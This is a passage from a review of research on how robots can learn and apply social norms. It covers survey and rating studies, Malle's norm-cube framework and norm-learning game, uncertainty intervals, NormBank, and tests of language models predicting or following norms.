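The model learns a list of numbers for each person (p), each scene (q) and each action (r). One number in each list might, for example, represent noise. It would be high for a person who minds noise, a scene in which noise matters and an action that makes noise, and the product of the three would affect the predicted rating. The b terms account for people who generally give high or low ratings, scenes that generally get them, and the overall average. The full model also uses a description of the scene.

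With information about who was rating, the best model's correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.31 to 0.57, and its typical error fell from 1.26 to 1.09 points on the five-point scale. Ozbey and colleagues conclude that differences between people are systematic and not just noise.

They are probably right, but some of these differences may have nothing to do with norms or preferences. Suppose Anna rates vacuuming, mopping and serving drinks 2, 2 and 4, while Ben rates them 3, 3 and 5. They agree about which actions are better, and Ben just rates everything one point higher. Learning Ben's b_person would improve the model's predictions for both of them, although a robot could behave the same way for both. Ozbey and colleagues don't test how much of the improvement comes from b_person alone. Comparing their model with one that included b_person but left out the p terms would show how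 much of the improvement could come from real differences in taste.

Identifying the rater made little difference in the second dataset, SocNav1, where people rated how a robot moves around others. The best model reached a correlation of 0.92 without information about who was rating and 0.94 with it. This could mean that people share norms about how a robot should move near them but have individual preferences about its chores. However, the SocNav1 ratings came from only 12 people, who may have been unusually similar. They averaged more than 770 ratings each, so each person may also have settled into a consistent way of rating.

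Ozbey and colleagues say their system fits "individual user norms", but a norm is shared by a community. What the model learns about Anna is closer to a preference, unless the people around her would object to the same things.

### Preferring an action and objecting to one

A middling rating on an appropriateness scale can mean either that the robot had better things to do or that it did something wrong. *InterSocialBench* (2026) separates these two judgments. Xu, Guo and five colleagues, all employees of Xdream Robotics, wrote 210 scenes about a companion robot at home and gave 40 of them to each of 100 people, using a Chinese questionnaire. For each scene, respondents could mark each of about ten possible actions as appropriate or inappropriate, or leave it unmarked, and they chose the one that the robot should put first.

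In one scene, the robot's battery is low and it has a task in about 25 minutes that requires it to move around. Of 17 respondents, 14 considered it appropriate to go and recharge, and 11 of the 16 who gave a valid first choice picked this action. Only one person's first choice was quietly keeping the user company, but 12 considered it appropriate. Most people would therefore accept either action, but recording only first choices would have made recharging look like the norm and staying with the user look like a violation of it.

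Across all the scenes, the most common first choice had the support of 51.5% of respondents on average. A robot that picked one of the possible actions at random would have done something the respondent considered appropriate 48% of the time and inappropriate 37% of the time. People therefore often accept several actions, but they also have many objections. (Language models gave less varied first choices than people did.)

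Some first choices may not be stable preferences. Xu and colleagues showed each respondent one scene twice. Forty-three people made the same first choice both times, 56 made a different one, and one person's result was missing. This is much more consistent than chance with ten or so actions to choose from, but many people still disagreed with their own earlier answers as well as with each other. The researchers caution that a single repeated scene can't show whether people were inattentive or really changed their minds. They don't report whether objections were more stable than first choices, which would be useful to know because norms depend more on what people object to.

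### When disagreement means there is no norm

Asking people separately what they prefer and what they object to helps show which disagreements matter. In an invented example, 20 patients say what the nurse-assistant robot should do when it has finished its work in a room and the patient is resting.

| Action | First choice | Appropriate | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait quietly | 9 | 18 | 0 |
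| Leave and come back later | 8 | 17 | 1 |
| Start a conversation | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Vacuum the floor | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The patients disagree about whether the robot should wait or leave, but hardly anyone objects to either. Both actions are therefore permitted, and the robot can follow each patient's preference without breaking a norm. Almost everyone objects to vacuuming, so the patients probably share a norm against it. If researchers asked only for first choices, they would miss this clear agreement about what the robot must not do.

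Conversation is the difficult case. About half of the 20 patients accept it and half object, so they have no shared norm about it, but smaller groups among them might. If most of the objections came from patients recovering from surgery, the norm could be that a robot should not talk to such patients. The disagreement would then be about context, as it was when Chinese participants wanted tact for friends and honesty for strangers. If the objections followed no such pattern, the robot would do best to ask each patient and remember the answer.

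Before drawing either conclusion, researchers would need to check that the patients had imagined the same situation. Some may have pictured a robot that talks loudly or a patient who is asleep. As in the allergy scenario, people who agree about the norm can give opposite answers if they differ about the facts. Asking for reasons helps detect this, as does describing the consequences in more detail and seeing whether the disagreement shrinks.

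All of these projects asked people for their own opinion, so even near-unanimous objections are only part of the evidence for a norm. Researchers could use Krupka and Weber's coordination game to test whether patients also expect others on the ward to object.

People may be poor judges of what others think. Doğan and colleagues showed small groups of evaluators 100 pictures from each of their two datasets and asked whether people would agree about the robot's actions. The evaluators were right 50% of the time for one dataset and 45% for the other, which is no better than guessing. The correct answers for MannersDB+ were uncertain because each picture had only about three ratings, but the evaluators also did no better than chance on the original dataset, where each picture had nearly 15.

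## Turning people's answers into norms a robot can use

A robot can't act on survey answers until someone has stored them in a form that its planning program can use. Malle and colleagues proposed a method for this in the chapter that introduced the nurse-assistant robot. It has four stages:

1. Identify the norms. Once designers have settled the robot's role and the community it will work in, researchers collect norms for the contexts it will meet. These form the starting norm base, which is the robot's first inventory.
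2. Implement them. A program without a body uses the starting norm base to plan how to carry out particular tasks.
3. Evaluate the result. People from the community comment on the program's plans, and their corrections turn the starting norm base into a refined one.
4. Repeat the implementation and evaluation while adding abilities, such as recognizing a place from photos and later from video. The physical robot starts work only after it has proved reliable in these evaluations.

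Malle and colleagues don't expect the starting norm base to be complete. They think specifying every norm in advance would be too cumbersome, and that a robot that only watched people would draw the wrong conclusions. An earlier paper from the group, *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, listed continuous updating as one of four properties of the human norm system.

### The norm cube

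Malle and colleagues picture the starting norm base as a cube with contexts along one edge, actions along another and deontic force along the third. Each filled cell is a norm that links an action (A) to a context (C) with a certain force (D_f):

N_k = C_i ↦ D_f(A_j)

For example, one cell could hold the norm that the robot should be quiet in a patient's room, with a force of 0.6. The cells are a simplification, because force varies continuously from −1 to +1. If each action has only one force in each context, the same information fits in a flat table with a row for each context, a column for each action and the force wherever a norm exists. This table closely resembles Price and Bouffard's grid, with force in place of appropriateness.

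A slice of the cube contains all the norms for one context. The robot uses only the slice for its current context and treats any action without an entry in that slice as irrelevant. Malle and colleagues base this approach on the short, fairly distinctive lists that people produced in the scene studies. But people often fail to list norms that they would recognize, so an empty cell can mean that nobody cares about an action or that nobody thought of it. For example, if no one had mentioned reading a patient's chart aloud in the lift, the robot would have no norm against it.

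The cube also omits prevalence, so if people demand two rules equally, a rule that everyone on the ward follows looks the same as one that half the staff ignore. The cube doesn't need to include the community, because the designers have already chosen one.

The force values could come from Malle's graded vocabulary, but the chapter doesn't give a conversion. A simple one would treat the steps on the 11-point rating scale as equal and rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1. "Suggested" would then have a force of 0.44, "expected" 0.79 and "required" 0.93.

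### Why norms are not simply extra rewards

Many planning programs use a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves from one state to another by choosing actions. The model specifies how likely each action is to lead to each state, and how much reward each step brings. The program then looks for the policy (a rule for what to do in each state) that earns the most reward over time. A delivery robot might earn a large reward for arriving with the medicine and lose a little for every second it takes.

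A designer could add norms to this model by giving the robot extra reward for being polite. Malle and colleagues have several objections:

- Norms give value to the action itself, whatever it leads to. A robot can deliver the same information politely or bluntly, and in both cases the patient ends up informed. A designer could reward the robot for making the patient happier, but it would then need a model of the patient's feelings. A robot that follows a norm of politeness doesn't need one.
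- Norms depend partly on what other people have done before, whereas a Markov decision process considers only the current state. Including everyone's past actions in the state would make the calculation unmanageable.
- Engineers can measure the time or energy a robot saves, and a kilowatt-hour means the same from one day to the next. The value of complying with a norm is often symbolic, and people may reassess it in a new situation.

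They therefore propose the reverse, treating efficiency as a norm. People on the ward would say how important it is for the robot to be fast, compared with being polite or stopping to answer a question. "Be efficient" might then have a force of 0.3, making it a mild prescription. The robot would look for a plan that achieves its goal while violating norms as little as possible. It would get no reward for compliance, because it is always complying with countless prohibitions and could otherwise collect unlimited reward just for not crashing into things.

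The difference from an ordinary reward function is smaller than it sounds. A penalty is a negative reward, and Malle and colleagues define reward as depending on the action as well as the states, so it could penalize bluntness directly. The main change is that the community, rather than an engineer, decides how much delay a polite answer is worth.

The group later returned to rewards in *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), which treats the norms for a context as a reward function that the robot has to infer from its teachers. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) also learn rewards from demonstrations of different norms. They combine these into one policy that can be adjusted to people's preferences, and they tested it on simulated delivery and emergency tasks in which norms conflict. Scheutz and Little, however, argue in *Using Simple Deontic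 Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* that standard reward learning is too slow for norms. Their program infers from expert demonstrations which actions are obligatory in a state and forces the learner to take them, so the learner has far fewer possibilities to explore.

### Choosing between conflicting norms

In an invented example, the nurse-assistant robot is crossing a patient's room on an errand when the patient asks it a question. The slice for patients' rooms contains three norms, shown here with their force: "be quiet" (0.6), "answer a patient's question" (0.8) and "be efficient" (0.3). The robot gives each violation a penalty equal to the norm's force and adds up the penalties for each plan. The last column shows the result if "the patient has asked something" is a separate context without the quiet norm.

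| Plan | Cost in a patient's room | Cost if the patient has asked something |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and answer | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Pass in silence | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With only the general context, the robot ignores the patient, because staying silent scores 0.1 better than answering. Hardly anyone on the ward would want this, although each of the three numbers is reasonable. This happens because the people who said an assistant should be quiet in a patient's room weren't thinking of a patient who had just asked something. With the separate context, the robot stops and answers.

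The separate context also makes the robot's choice less sensitive to errors in the numbers. In the general context, the robot would have answered if the force of "be quiet" had been just under 0.5 instead of 0.6, and no survey can measure force that precisely. In the new context, the gap between the two plans is 0.5, so small errors don't change the choice.

Adding the costs is an assumption, because Malle and colleagues say the robot should minimize them but don't say how to combine them. If the robot compared only the strongest norm that each plan violates, it would have answered the patient even in the general context, since 0.6 is less than 0.8. Addition also allows several courtesies to outweigh a duty, which would be worrying if the duty concerned a patient's safety. For example, three norms of 0.3 add up to 0.9, which is more than the duty to answer.

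As a safeguard, Malle and colleagues suggest requiring the robot to consult a supervisor before it trades off any norm below a threshold "such as D_f < 0.5". Taken literally, this would make the robot ask about mild courtesies but not about its strongest duties. They may have meant −0.5, which would single out the strong prohibitions.

Splitting contexts also has a drawback, because the number of contexts grows quickly. Malle and colleagues would start with about a dozen, such as the hallway, the break room and a patient's room, and add variants for when a doctor or visitor is present. Five yes-or-no features would give each place up to 32 variants, or 384 for 12 places. Most variants would share most of their norms, so a designer could store the general norms once and add only the exceptions. The robot would then need a rule that an exception cancels the general norm, since otherwise "be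 quiet" would still count against answering.

Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, developed a logic for inferring which norms a speaker believes from a series of statements that may contradict each other. The conflicting norms may concern the same behaviour, a behaviour and a special case of it, or two behaviours that partly overlap. The reasoning is defeasible, which means new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Olson also implemented the theory as a program, and one of his three evaluations tested how it turned 105 English sentences into norms.

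### The norm-learning game

Malle and colleagues want people to find mistakes such as the unanswered question before the robot meets any patients. In their norm-learning game, a teacher from the community tells the program where it is and what its task is, for example that it is at the front desk and must take Ms. Jones her medication. The program proposes a series of actions, and the teacher can correct three kinds of error:

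- The program may mistake the context or fail to distinguish two variants of it, as the robot that ignored the patient did. The teacher names the right context and may point out features that identify it.
- The program may lack a norm. The teacher adds it, for example that the robot needs the chief physician's permission when it picks up pain medication.
- The program may give a norm the wrong force. It might plan to walk into a room because the door is open, although announcing itself is more important. The teacher says which action should take priority, or describes the norm with a word such as "required".

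Corrections to a norm's force are the hardest to use. If entering has a force of 0.5 and the teacher says that announcing matters more, the force of announcing could be 0.51 or 0.9. The robot should also do both, so the teacher means that announcing should come first. Malle and colleagues recognize that priority often means "do X before Y" and note that representing this would require a logic that can express time.

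Prohibitions are hard to learn by watching. The game is useful for teaching them because a program can propose a forbidden action without harming anyone. Malle and colleagues expect teachers to volunteer prescriptions more readily than prohibitions, so the program may have to propose forbidden actions often. It could also compare feedback from all its teachers and ask about any contradictions.

In the first version, which is text-based, the teacher states the context, chooses actions from a limited list and gives only certain types of feedback. In 2020, the group was also developing a virtual-reality version in which people would watch a simulated robot move around a hospital.

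### How people teach, and what a program can learn from them

Malle and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a full test of their model was "yet to come". Later studies have tested parts of the teaching process. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), participants taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. They could instruct the robot or evaluate an action it proposed, and 89.5% did both. They adapted their method to the difficulty of the task, the robot's latest action and its progress so far. Chi and Malle (2023) report in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* that people's developing trust in the robot also affects which method they choose.

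These findings are a problem for learning programs that accept only one kind of teaching. *Teaching is a Process* (2026), which deals with teaching robots in general, identifies five groups of signals that people use intuitively, including evaluations, corrections and demonstrations. Teachers may also deliberately hold back to make the robot more independent or to test what it has learned. A nurse who says nothing when a robot enters without knocking may approve, may not have noticed, or may be waiting to see whether it corrects itself.

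Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, built a program that learns from both instruction and evaluation. The program had to find a goal in a grid of 50 coloured cells while avoiding prohibited rooms. It estimated how much reward each colour was worth. When a teacher named the right move, the program adjusted its estimates to make that move more likely. When the teacher scored a move, the program became more or less likely to repeat it, depending on the score.

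The teachers were also programs, and they switched between instruction and evaluation at random. A mixture of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation seemed the best compromise, since more instruction tended to reduce violations and more evaluation tended to help the learner reach the goal. People choose between the two methods systematically, so Hsiung and colleagues think people might teach the learner better or faster, but they did not test this.

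Teaching worked badly when the teacher scored each move by its long-term consequences. Learners that gave weight to future rewards reached the goal but broke many norms, while those that gave future rewards little weight broke few norms but hardly ever reached the goal. Hsiung and colleagues explain that the learner took each score as a comment on its last move, when the teacher meant it as a judgment of the long-term future. The result also illustrates the concern about rewards, because a single score had to cover both progress toward the goal and compliance with norms. A method that judged only the latest move and penalized violations immediately avoided the problem.

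The group's follow-up paper, *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, reports that the program learned faster when teachers could say which rooms were acceptable instead of commenting on individual steps. But a prohibited room in a grid is a very simple norm. On a ward, the same room may be open to the robot in the morning and closed to it while a doctor examines the patient.

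Teaching a robot may also change how much people trust it. In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, Chi and Malle (2024) tested whether the interaction itself affects trust and, as the title indicates, concluded that it can build trust even if the robot learns imperfectly. This should help keep teachers involved, but it could also lead them to stop correcting the robot too soon. Malle and colleagues want people's trust to be one of the conditions for deployment, so designers would also need a separate measure of how often the robot still breaks norms.

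### How sure the robot should be

A robot that has asked two people about a norm should be less certain than one that has asked two hundred. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle represent this uncertainty with an interval [α, β] between 0 and 1. They take the idea from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. α is the share of evidence for the norm, and β is 1 minus the share against it. In one of their examples, the norm that talking is forbidden in a library has the interval [0.3, 0.6], so 0.3 of the evidence supports the norm, 0.4 counts against it and 0.3 doesn't settle the matter.

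The program updates both ends of the interval with each new piece of evidence:

new value = p₁ × old value + p₂ × value from the new evidence

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1 and determine how much the program relies on its existing information. In an invented, simplified example, p₁ is 0.8 and the robot asks patients whether it may start a conversation. A clear yes counts as 1 at both ends, and a clear no as 0.

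| Answers so far | Interval |
|---|---|
| None | [0, 1] |
| Yes | [0.20, 1] |
| Yes, yes | [0.36, 1] |
| Yes, yes, no | [0.29, 0.80] |

Each answer shrinks the interval to 80% of its previous width, whether or not the patients agree, so after 20 answers the width would be about 0.01. If patients had alternated between yes and no, the interval would lie near 0.5. The robot could then tell that it had asked enough people and that they disagreed, whereas an interval of [0, 1] would mean that it hadn't asked anyone. A single probability of 0.5 could represent either case.

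The interval measures how good the evidence for a norm is, not the norm's deontic force. For example, a robot could be almost certain that a ward has a mild norm of saying good morning. Malle and colleagues suggest that force and prevalence could each have their own interval.

Sarathy and colleagues tried the method on people's answers from the norm detection task about what is permitted in a library and in a boardroom. Four of the actions appeared in both places but were more acceptable in one than in the other. Walking, for example, was fine in the library but hardly permissible in the boardroom. They report that the program could learn the norms of each place while moving between the two. However, it learned from direct yes-or-no answers, which are much clearer than what a robot would see in a real library.

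The method can also use observed behaviour, counting a quiet visitor as support for the duty to be quiet. But the visitor may simply have nobody to talk to, so it is again hard to tell norms from habits. The method can also handle only a limited number of actions, because the program considers every combination of norms that might hold. There are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, combinations for 14 actions and about 10³⁰ for 100 actions, which is too many for any computer to list.

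### The robot that asked

In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) applied the intervals to a physical robot, the humanoid Pepper. They drove it to ten places on the Penn State University campus, two each of five kinds. At each place, Pepper filmed its surroundings and reported either the kind of place or that the kind was new to it. It was right at four of the five places of a new kind and four of the five of a kind it had already seen. It then asked up to three randomly chosen yes-or-no questions, each about whether it was allowed to do one of six actions there. The table shows what it learned, with a dash for actions it hadn't asked about.

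| Action | Bathroom | Classroom | Library | Office | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk loudly | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [1, 1] |
| Talk quietly | [1, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [1, 1] | [0.5, 1] |
| Be quiet | [1, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [1, 1] |
| Listen | [1, 1] | [1, 1] | – | [1, 1] | [1, 1] |
| Watch | [0, 0] | – | [1, 1] | – | [1, 1] |
| Walk | [1, 1] | – | – | [1, 1] | – |

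(The text of the paper says that Pepper never asked about watching in the library, so the dash there may belong in a different row.)

Pepper turned a single yes into [1, 1], which means complete certainty, whereas the method of Sarathy and colleagues would start from [0, 1] and narrow the interval gradually. When the experimenter said no to talking quietly in one library and then yes in the other, the interval became [0, 0.5]. Half of the evidence counted against the norm and none supported it, even though one of the two answers was yes. The intervals of [0.5, 1] presumably come from a yes followed by a no. If so, the interval depended on the order of the answers.

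The table also shows that every time Pepper asked again about the same action in the same kind of place, it got the opposite answer. Pepper could ask at most 30 questions. It needed 24 to fill the 24 cells that have an interval and a second question for each of the six mixed intervals, which left none for a repeat that got the same answer. The experimenter based the answers on earlier norm research and may have varied them to show how the intervals change, so the study can't show whether a robot would settle on stable norms by asking real library users.

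One answer was about a machine's own conduct. The experimenter said that "watch", which meant taking pictures with the camera, was not permitted in a bathroom. Pepper had already filmed the bathroom to find out where it was. A ward robot with a rule against filming patients would have the same problem, and would need another way to recognize their rooms, such as a map or a sign on the door.

Ayub and Wagner showed that a robot can collect norms by asking people questions, with three questions taking about ten seconds. The robot did not yet use those norms to choose its actions, which they left to future work.

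### Norms written by experts

Designers can also have experts write the norms. For a robot on a hospital ward, the experts might draw on social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. A legal rule could forbid the robot from telling visitors a patient's diagnosis, and an empathetic one could require it to fetch a nurse when a patient is distressed. Experts can include duties that the public doesn't know about and dangers too rare for anyone to list in a minute.

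Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, offer a formal way to write such norms. They group them into "institutions", each of which consists of roles, actions, objects and the norms that connect them. In a shop, for instance, one norm is that a buyer must pay a seller:

must((buyer, pay, seller))

Other norms specify where something happens, what must happen first, or how many agents may have a role, such as one goalkeeper per team. For example, a ward could require the assistant to announce itself before it enters, but the norm cube can't express this rule.

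The norms are written in terms of roles, actions and objects rather than particular people or machines. A separate step, called grounding, assigns agents to the roles, behaviours to the actions and physical things to the objects. When children play football in a meadow, for example, the meadow serves as the field and two trees serve as the goalposts. Robots in a tournament can use the same institution with different groundings. Tomic and colleagues use the framework to check whether behaviour conforms to the norms and to plan behaviour that does. They worked through a trading example and demonstrated the framework on real robots.

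Grounding builds the transfer assumption into the system, because whoever takes on a role gets all of its norms. If a ward's rules allowed a nurse to give medication by force in an emergency, a robot in the same role would also have that permission, although people in earlier studies accepted this from a human but not from a machine. Designers can avoid this by defining a separate role for the robot, but they would have to ask people which norms belong to that role.

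The basic "must" and "must not" also lack degrees, so when a robot can't obey two rules at once, it can't tell which one matters more to the people on the ward. The experts could give each rule a numerical weight, but their training doesn't cover how strongly patients and nurses demand each action. A hospital could have experts write the legal and safety rules as fixed limits and have the people on the ward judge how strong every other rule should be.

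## Norm inventories drawn from text and language models

Surveying people about every action in every context is slow, because one ward's inventory could have 4,000 cells that each need several people's judgements. But developers have trained language models on much of what people have written about manners over the centuries. If a model could give the same answers as nurses and patients, designers could fill an inventory without a survey. They might not need an inventory at all if the model that plans the robot's actions already applied the right norms.

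### NormBank

An early attempt, *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), divided the work between a language model and people to build a collection of 155,423 norms covering 70,215 situations. Each situation's description has up to five parts and draws on the work of the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a play.

| Part | Examples | Main source of the options |
|---|---|---|
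| Setting | restaurant, bus, hospital | a database of common knowledge and labelled film scenes |
| Environment | time of day, noise, country | research on how norms form |
| Role | waiter, customer | GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI |
| Attribute | age, religion, medical condition | research on social categories |
| Behaviour | drinking alcohol, going on a date | GPT-3 |

The researchers typed prompts such as "Some roles at a casino:" and had GPT-3 continue the list, which produced 928 roles for 129 settings. They also prompted GPT-3 for behaviours that people would not expect, so that the collection would go beyond typical cases.

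American workers on Mechanical Turk wrote the norms. Each worker received a setting and a behaviour, and described circumstances in which the behaviour would be "expected", "okay" or "unexpected". In Malle's norm generation task, by contrast, people saw the place and had to think of the actions. Here is one NormBank entry in full:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Setting | dentist's office |
| Behaviour | spit |
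| Label | unexpected |
| Conditions | the person's role is "dentist", or the person's role is "patient" and the person's behaviour is "checking in" |

The entry allows for a patient who is rinsing after treatment. Such combinations matter because a designer can't always infer the norm for a combination from the norms for its parts. Ziems and colleagues point out that a waiter may normally drink soda, and people may normally drink soda while working, but a waiter may not drink soda while working. For the same reason, the nurse-assistant robot needed a separate context for a patient who has just asked a question.

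The labels are less useful to a robot because they mix what people should do with what they usually do. "Expected" covers both what duty requires and what people are very likely to do, and "unexpected" covers both what is taboo and what is rare. Putting milk in coffee and queueing to buy it could therefore get the same label. A robot that looked up an "unexpected" action could not tell whether the action would offend people or only surprise them.

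The entries are also uncertain. The researchers trained the workers carefully, tested them and paid them a median of $30 an hour, with a bonus for every condition they added. The bonus encouraged detail, some of which may have been unnecessary. Other people who evaluated a sample judged the label correct for only 55% of the situations. Ziems and colleagues attribute the disagreements to differences in background. For example, one worker wrote that honouring one's ancestors is normal at Cambodian New Year, and another who didn't know the custom marked it as unexpected. That explains some of the disagreements, but a hospital couldn't rely on entries that fail this test almost half the time.

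Evaluators judged 61% of the situations generated by a later version of GPT-3 correct, slightly more than for those written by human workers. The workers were asked to find unusual circumstances, while GPT-3's answers seem to have been more typical and therefore easier to agree with, so the higher score doesn't mean that GPT-3 was more accurate about the norms.

All the workers were English speakers living in the United States in 2022, and the researchers have no data on how quickly the entries will go out of date. They describe the norms as observations of social life. Users must agree not to treat them as advice, but a robot that consulted an entry before acting would come close to doing so.

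### Predicting how Americans rate behaviour

Newer models are much better at estimating what people consider appropriate. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) extended Price and Bouffard's grid to 555 pairs (37 behaviours in 15 situations), such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. The study also had 555 participants, all American, who each rated 50 pairs from 0 ("extremely inappropriate") to 9 ("extremely appropriate").

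The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average American rating of each pair. Its estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the averages. The researchers also measured how far each participant's ratings were from the averages. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer than the ratings of all 555 participants, or 553 of them when the estimates were rounded to whole numbers like the participants' ratings. In a second study, Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer to the averages than 98.7% of the participants, GPT-5 was closer than 97.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4 was closer than 96.0%.

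The comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average while people gave their own ratings. Suppose five people rate singing on a bus 2 and five rate it 8. The average is 5, so a model that predicts 5 makes no error, while every person is off by 3, even though all ten may know that opinion is divided. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison on the grounds that someone who rates appropriateness is estimating a shared standard. That is partly true, but asking people to predict the average too, or having them play Krupka and Weber's coordination game, would be a fairer test.

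Some of GPT-4.5's estimates were far off:

| Behaviour and situation | GPT-4.5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 3.02 | 7.72 |
| Read in church | 2.73 | 6.43 |
| Run at a football game | 7.77 | 4.55 |
| Kiss at the movies | 7.41 | 4.57 |
| Drink water at a job interview | 7.85 | 5.39 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that these errors may reflect the difference between learning from text and experiencing social situations. Another possible cause is that the pairs don't specify a role or purpose, so the model's answers may fit a different person from the one participants imagined. For example, running at a football game is right for a player but odd for a spectator, and someone reading in church may have a prayer book or a thriller.

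The models' errors were also correlated, which limits the benefit of consulting several of them. If four models all underrate reading in church, averaging their answers will not correct the mistake, and their agreement will make the wrong average look reliable.

The results are good evidence that a model can draft a grid of human conduct in familiar American settings, but no pair in the study involved a robot. To use the grid for a robot, a designer would still have to assume that norms for people transfer to robots. Asking a model directly about robots avoids this assumption, but the model's estimates may be worse because people have written far more about behaviour in church than about robots on hospital wards.

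### Household scenes written by language models

In *ROBOT VALUES*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) used models to create almost everything, from the scenes to people's reactions to the robot. Their dataset has 8,707 household scenes and 59,612 possible robot actions. In one scene, water is on the hallway floor and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot can mop up the water before someone slips, or it can comfort her.

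The researchers built the scenes in several steps:

1. They took a profile, such as a person's country, age, health and job, from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's values. They added a room and a time of day.
2. A language model wrote a scene in which a household robot has to choose what to do.
3. A model proposed 17 actions, each of which put a different value first. Ten of the values were the household norms from Li and colleagues' survey.
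4. A model wrote a reaction to each action for every person affected, in that person's voice, and stated whether the person would support or oppose it. A model then used these reactions to decide which value the action served.
5. An image generator drew the scene as the robot would see it.

Another model filtered the results at each stage, and one researcher spent about 30 hours checking the remaining images. Of 16,000 candidate scenes, 54% were kept.

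Han and colleagues gave the scenes to ten vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Developers now use such models to plan robots' actions. The ten included versions of Qwen3-VL, Cosmos-Reason2, Molmo2 and InternVL3. Most had between 2 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards, so larger models might behave differently.

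When a model chose an action, the researchers counted this as a win for that action's value over the values of the other actions. They summarized the wins with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each value a positive score s. The probability that value i wins against value j is:

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

If safety scored 3 and privacy scored 1, for example, the model would choose safety over privacy 3 / (3 + 1) = 75% of the time. Safety and accommodation (adjusting to what people are doing) scored consistently high across the models, while privacy and the security of sensitive information tended to score low.

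Instructions often failed to change these preferences. When the researchers told a model to put a particular value first and its usual choice already served that value, it chose correctly 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the model. When the instruction conflicted with its usual choice, it chose correctly only 13% to 25% of the time, while random choice would have scored about 20%. Even when a model could identify which value an action served, it usually failed to choose that action. Further training on the dataset raised one small model's score in the conflicting cases from 18% to 78%.

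A hospital could use a test like this to check whether its robot will put privacy first when told to, but not to learn whether patients want that. The profiles come from real survey respondents, but those people never saw the scenes, and a model wrote the reactions to the robot attributed to them. If the models used for this underrate privacy, the dataset may too. Han and colleagues used several families of models to reduce such biases, but this helps only if the families don't share them.

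The low scores for privacy could be reasonable if the privacy at stake in most scenes is minor and the danger is serious. Asking 15 people about every action would take nearly 900,000 ratings, but even a small sample would show whether the models' priorities match people's.

### Norms that nobody mentions

Other researchers have tested whether a model acts on a norm that they chose in advance. In *NormAct*, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each planned a robot's actions in 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 kinds of task. The robot could complete every task with or without breaking a norm. For example, it could cross a road at the crosswalk or elsewhere. Each model planned every scene once with no cue, once with a broad cue such as "traffic rules", and once with the rule itself.

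| Guidance | Followed the norm | Followed it and completed the errand |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| Broad cue | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Stated rule | 63.8% | 50.6% |

Without a cue, the models completed the errand 67.4% of the time but followed norms far less often. In scenes designed to test whether they would stay out of private rooms, they complied only 0.7% of the time. Stating the rule raised compliance to 71.3%, so the models were evidently able to follow it.

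Stating the rule also changed the kinds of mistakes the models made. Failures to recognize the relevant norm fell from 47.3% of trials to 12.5%. Cases in which a model completed the errand but broke the norm, or followed the norm but failed the errand, rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. A robot that waits for a patient's permission might therefore still fail to deliver the medicine.

The researchers also tested whether an inventory would help by giving Gemini 3 Pro several kinds of extra information, including the five NormBank entries that a search program retrieved for the scene.

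| Information given to Gemini 3 Pro | Followed the norm | Followed it and completed the errand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five NormBank entries | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Broad cue | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Cue that a small trained model wrote from the picture | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| Human description of the relevant facts | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Stated rule | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The NormBank entries barely helped, while a description of the scene that mentioned no norm worked almost as well as the rule. *NormAct* concludes that models have more trouble noticing the relevant evidence than knowing general norms. This is plausible, but the people who wrote the descriptions had already picked out the facts that mattered, which is the hardest part of the robot's job. Nobody independently checked whether the five NormBank entries were relevant, so the search may have found the wrong norms, or Gemini may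 have ignored the right ones.

The result is more a reason to use an inventory carefully than to do without one. If a robot with Malle and colleagues' starting norm base can recognize a patient's room, it can look up the specific rule for that setting, and specific rules helped the most.

Some of *NormAct*'s norms may not be what people want from a robot. For example, without a cue, the models never washed a used dish when the scene called for it, but it would take a survey to find out whether people expect this of a robot on another errand. *NormAct* also warns that its scores reflect the behaviour its designers defined, not social norms in general.

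### Which mug?

Norms also help people understand requests. When there is a clean mug and a dirty one, someone serving drinks who asks for "the mug" probably means the clean one, while someone washing up probably means the dirty one. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, tested whether language models can use norms in this way.

The researchers started with 120 written scenes in which a person asks a robot for something ambiguous, and predicted which object people would choose based on the norm. They then showed the scenes to 210 people, who could choose more than one object, and kept only the 51 scenes in which the predicted object got the most votes or tied for the most. Although these researchers specialize in norms, they misjudged people's most common answer in more than half of their scenes, which is a strong argument for asking people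 before building a test or an inventory.

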